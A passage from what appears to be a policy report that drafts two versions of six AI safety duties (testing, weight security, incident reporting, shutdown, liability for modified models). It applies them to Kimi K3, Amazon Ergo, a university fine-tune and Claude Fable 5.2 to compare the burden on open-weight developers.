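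A fixed schedule could also bias the independent risk evaluation that each model must pass. If a lab would lose its antitrust protection by missing a date, both the lab and its evaluator would have a reason to overlook a bad result. If a model fails the evaluation, the agreement should let the lab publish a weaker model or skip that release without penalty.

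## Two drafts of the same duties applied to four releases

This section writes six duties in two ways and applies both versions to real models to show how much of the burden on open developers comes from the wording. The control draft assumes that a developer always keeps control of its model. The revised draft follows the drafting rules developed earlier in this report. Both take some wording from California's SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act and Ball's (2025) sample statute for Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. In both, a "listed capability" means the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks beyond a limit the regulator has published.

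### The control draft

| Duty | Wording | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | This Act covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, any model from a developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI in the preceding 36 months, and any modified copy of either. | Compute line: SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Spending line: Ball. Modified copies: written for this example. |
| 2. Testing | The developer shall test the model for listed capabilities before release, and keep safeguards against them working for as long as anyone uses the model. | Written for this example |
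| 3. Security | The developer shall protect the weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. | FRONTIER Act, without the word "nonpublic" |
| 4. Incidents | The developer shall monitor use of the model and report within 72 hours any unauthorised modification of the weights, loss of control or catastrophic harm. | FRONTIER Act, except the duty to monitor |
| 5. Shutdown | The developer shall be able to shut down every copy. | Written for this example |
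| 6. Modified models | Anyone who modifies a model is its developer. The original developer also answers for harm from modified copies. | First sentence: Ball. Second: written for this example. |

No current bill contains all six clauses, but real texts have come close to some of them. For instance, early drafts of SB 1047 required a full shutdown.

### The revised draft

| Duty | Wording | Origin |
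|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | This Act covers any model that meets the same compute or spending line, and any other model for which the regulator gives notice of credible evidence of a listed capability. | As above. The notice power is written for this example. |
| 2. Testing | Before release, the developer shall test the model without its safeguards, and in each distribution mode it will use, including any form a skilled person could make from what that mode provides for up to 1% of the training cost. It shall not use a mode in which the model exceeds a limit. A comparison may replace these tests if it shows that the model is no more capable, after the same modifications, than one whose weights have been public for 90 days. | "Distribution mode": Ball. The rest is written for this example. |
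| 3. Security | The developer shall protect unreleased weights. | Ball |
| 4. Incidents | Developers and hosts shall report within 72 hours any theft of unreleased weights, catastrophic harm, or loss of control causing death, injury or property loss that they learn of. A developer that learns of a serious new danger shall stop distributing the model and warn the regulator, the public and every host it knows of. | 72 hours: FRONTIER Act. Loss of control: Ball. Hosts and warnings: written for this example. |
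| 5. Shutdown | Developers and hosts shall each be able to stop the copies they run or that others run on their behalf. | Written for this example. Ball asks developers to describe whether they can shut down hosted copies. |
| 6. Modified models | Anyone who knowingly or recklessly increases a listed capability, or removes a safeguard against one, and then supplies the model or uses it outside testing, is its developer for the resulting harm. The original developer answers for dangers present at release and for carelessness about foreseeable modifications. | Narrowed from Ball's definition |

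If a model stays within every limit without its safeguards, or passes the comparison, clauses 3 to 5 do not apply to it, except for the duty to warn.

Ball's statute uses "distribution mode" to mean how people receive a model, such as through downloadable weights, a full open-source release, a hosted service or a copy installed on a device. The term serves only to guide courts in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. Courts should consider the distribution mode and whether anyone had "material control", but neither creates a presumption for or against liability. The revised draft uses the term for testing instead, where it can change a release before any harm happens.

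A person has material control only if they have both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system. The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires users to obey the law, so a criminal with a private copy has the ability but arguably not the authority. Moonshot has no ability to direct that copy, so a court could find that nobody had material control. The revised draft avoids this because its test depends only on who runs the copy.

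Ball's word "unreleased" is slightly better than the FRONTIER Act's "nonpublic". If a thief posts a closed model's weights online, the weights are now public, but the developer still hasn't released them and should still have to limit the damage. However, one deadline in Ball's statute would be dangerous for open weights. A company that is already covered when the law passes and plans to release a new model within 180 days gets 120 days after that release to publish its safety framework, so the weights could be public for four months before the framework is.

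The rule proposed earlier did not include the words "knowingly or recklessly", which are added here. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so without those words a university that fine-tuned a model to work with old climate software could be held responsible for someone else's cyberattack.

### The four releases

| | Kimi K3 | Amazon Ergo | A university's version of Ergo | Claude Fable 5.2 |
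|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 2.8 trillion | 1.1 trillion | As Ergo | Unknown |
| Weights used on each token | 104 billion | 55 billion | As Ergo | Unknown |
| Text needed to reach 10^26 operations | 160 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens | As Ergo | Unknown |
| AI spending over 36 months | Unknown, assumed above $1 billion | Assumed above $1 billion | $20,000 on this model (invented) | Assumed above $1 billion |
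| Release | Weights public since 27 July 2026 | Weights public since 1 December 2026 | Weights about to be published | Hosted service only |
| Assumed test results | Within every limit | Within every limit | Within every limit | Over a limit without safeguards, within it with them |

The sizes come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Neither model's training compute is known. At six operations per weight per token, training either model with 10^26 operations would take far more text than developers are known to use, so a law with only that threshold would probably cover neither.

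Developers can also get more ability from the same amount of compute than they used to. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports Amazon's estimate that Ergo uses its training compute 19.6 times as efficiently as the base version of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, when tested on code kept out of training. If that ratio held at larger scales, a model built like Ergo would need only about 5 × 10^24 operations to perform as well on code as a model built like Kimi K2 and trained with 10^26.

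Both models fall within scope because of the spending threshold. Amazon had revenue of $201.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), so it is safe to assume that it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Moonshot's spending is harder to establish, because Ball's statute measures spending by American accounting rules and a Chinese start-up may never publish such figures. If Moonshot had spent less than $1 billion, the control draft would not cover Kimi K3 at all, but the regulator could still cover it by notice under the revised draft.

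*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* places Kimi K3 very near the frontier when it came out. In hacking tests by UK AISI / CAISI, however, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten, but that network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-maintained one. It is therefore reasonable to assume that Kimi K3 stays within the limits for cyber, but the tests did not cover a retrained copy or biology.

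Ergo ranks second among open models on Artificial Analysis's general index, with 38 points against 46.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to International Business Times Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). Amazon assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, according to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*. That list does not mention weapons risks, though Amazon may have tested for them too.

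The example assumes that Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 closed, as ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports it did with Claude Fable 5.

### Results under each draft

The control draft applies all six duties to all four releases. The table uses the costs and harms from the earlier worked example, in which testing an open model costs $5 million, which is $3 million more than testing a closed one.

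| Release | Draft | Duties the developer can meet | Duties it cannot meet | Tax on openness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Control | Testing before release, reporting known incidents | Lasting safeguards, security, monitoring, shutdown | Yes, if publishing is worth over $8m to Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 | Revised | Full tests, warnings | None | No: $3m extra cost, $8m extra harm prevented |
| Ergo | Control | Testing before release, reporting known incidents | Lasting safeguards, security, monitoring, shutdown | Yes, if publishing is worth over $0.8m to Amazon |
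| Ergo | Revised | Comparison with Kimi K3, warnings | None | No, if it passes the comparison |
| University's version | Control | Reporting known incidents, and testing if it can find $5m | Lasting safeguards, security, monitoring, shutdown | Yes |
| University's version | Revised | None apply | None | No |
| Fable 5.2 | Control | All, though some attackers will get past the safeguards | None | No, because the weights are closed |
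| Fable 5.2 | Revised | All | None | No, because the weights are closed |

No open developer can comply with the control draft, so each would lose the whole value of publishing. That value is surely above $0.8 million for Ergo, which advertises Amazon's chips, a business that International Business Times Australia puts at more than $25 billion a year. It is less certain that the loss outweighs the harm prevented for Kimi K3, because a ban near the frontier prevents more harm, including some that tests would miss. Moonshot does earn something from publication, since its licence requires large companies that sell the model as a service to sign a separate agreement.

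The university fares worst. It would have to spend 250 times its project's budget on tests, and it would still break the law when it published. Amazon would also be responsible for whatever the university's copy did, which gives Amazon a reason to forbid modification in its licence. The licence now allows modification, subject to an acceptable use policy.

Under the revised draft, Ergo's result depends on a comparison with Kimi K3 that nobody has published. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher overall, but its weights were released too recently to be used. They had been public for only 27 days when Amazon released Ergo, compared with 127 for Kimi K3. Ergo should easily pass the comparison on biology, because it is built mainly for software work. It might not pass on hacking, because programming skill carries over to hacking and Ergo beat even Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own software engineering test.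 If Ergo failed on hacking alone, Amazon would have to run the full cyber test but not the biological one. Either way, a closed Ergo would need much the same comparison, so openness would add little to the cost at this stage.

Amazon already divides responsibility roughly as the revised draft does. ABC Money reports that Amazon promises to cover intellectual-property claims over Ergo's output for customers who use the model through its cloud service, while people who run their own copies are responsible for securing them. Moonshot's licence goes further and disclaims all liability. This may bind people who accept the licence, but clause 6 would still apply to an attack on a hospital using Kimi K3, because the hospital never accepted it.

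### If the open model proves dangerous

Suppose the regulator's limit for hacking is ten successful exploits in the 41 tasks, and that Kimi K3 reaches 20, the level of the best closed models, after evaluators cheaply retrain it.

Under the control draft, Moonshot could not lawfully publish Kimi K3 whether the model was harmless or dangerous, so the test does not affect whether the weights are released.

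Under the revised draft, the result stops publication. It would probably also stop the hosted service, at least for a while, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive tasks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. Moonshot could add filters to its service, pass a second test and start selling access again. Filters would not make the weights publishable, so Moonshot would have to remove the ability itself before publishing them, as it tried to do for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

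So it may be legal to sell a model but illegal to publish it. This is the largest inequality left in the revised draft, and the worked example's figures justify it. Once the danger is certain, open release does $110 million of harm and closed release does $30 million, so the ban taxes openness only if publishing is worth more than $80 million to Moonshot.

If evaluators instead discovered the danger after the weights were released, Moonshot would have to stop distributing them and warn the hosts it knows of. Its restrictive licence would help, because companies that sell access to models need Moonshot's agreement if they and their affiliates earn over $20 million a year. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot should therefore have a contract with most of the large hosts and know whom to contact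 there. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, so it has no comparable list of hosts. A voluntary register would provide one without restricting anybody's use. Neither the licence nor a register would cover private copies, and the Kimi K3 licence doesn't require companies that use the model only internally to sign anything.

### If an equal model is already public

Kimi K3 did not have this advantage, because it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the most capable open model before it. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11. Moonshot would therefore have had to run the full tests.

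If a model as capable as Kimi K3 had already been available for 90 days, the control draft would still prevent Kimi K3's publication, although withholding it would protect almost nobody. The revised draft would require a $500,000 comparison instead of the $5 million test, and the extra cost of openness would nearly disappear.

This treats open developers unequally. The first to reach a new level pays for the full tests, and those who match it three months later pay a tenth as much. That difference follows the risk, because the first release is the one that adds danger. The 90-day rule follows the risk less closely. If Ergo matched Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking but exceeded Kimi K3, Amazon could pay for a full cyber test in December or wait until 2 February 2027 and need only the comparison, even though Ergo would not have changed. A regulator could reasonably choose 60 days instead.

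### If a closed model's weights come out later

If Anthropic replaced Fable 5.2 and decided to publish the old weights, the control draft would forbid the release no matter how old the model was, because its duties to monitor and shut down every copy never expire.

The revised draft treats publication as a new distribution mode, so Anthropic would have to test the bare model and its foreseeable modifications. Fable 5.2 would fail, because the example assumes that it exceeds a limit without safeguards.

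Anthropic could wait until an equally capable open model had been public for 90 days. If open models take two to seven months to catch up, the wait would end five to ten months after Fable 5.2's release. But under the revised draft, no covered developer may publish a model that exceeds the limit, so that model could come only from a developer that ignored the law or was beyond its reach. If every country enforced the same rule, no such model would appear, and Fable 5.2 would stay closed forever.

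For a biological capability that may be the right result. For hacking it is probably wrong, since defenders gradually repair the flaws a given model can find. The draft needs one more sentence:

> The regulator shall review each limit at least once a year and raise it when defences have reduced the harm a capability can cause.

### Inequalities that remain

Open releases near the frontier still take longer. In the earlier example, a team took six weeks to test an open model and three to test a closed one. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. A six-week test of the weights starting on launch day would have delayed their publication until 27 August. Moonshot could have kept selling access in the meantime, provided the service had passed a separate test of its own. A lab with no service would have earned nothing while it waited. The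 delay is justified for the same reason as the extra $3 million, but a lab could avoid part of the delay by submitting its model before training ends.

The continuing duties, by contrast, fall more heavily on closed developers. Of the four releases, only Fable 5.2 has to meet clauses 3 to 5 in full. These duties apply because Fable 5.2 is dangerous without its safeguards, though Anthropic might call them a tax on closed models. The draft would not let anyone publish the weights of such a model, but it lets Anthropic sell Fable 5.2 on the condition that it guards the weights and keeps an off switch.

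The difference between Amazon and Moonshot is harder to defend. An American regulator can fine Amazon, but it may have no practical way to make Moonshot, which is in Beijing, test a model before publishing it. If Moonshot refused, the law could still forbid American hosts from offering an untested Kimi K3, though that would not affect private copies.

The government could reduce this inequality by testing foreign models itself. Just Security reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, although the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The two institutes published their Kimi K3 results seven days after the launch and four days before the weights came out. They ran only a selection of tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and evaluators could not have retrained it until they had the weights. If the government tested Kimi K3 after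 the weights came out, American hosts would know whether they could offer it, but Amazon would still be paying for tests that Moonshot got for free. The government would treat the two developers more equally if it charged hosts a share of the cost and gave Amazon the same publicly funded test.
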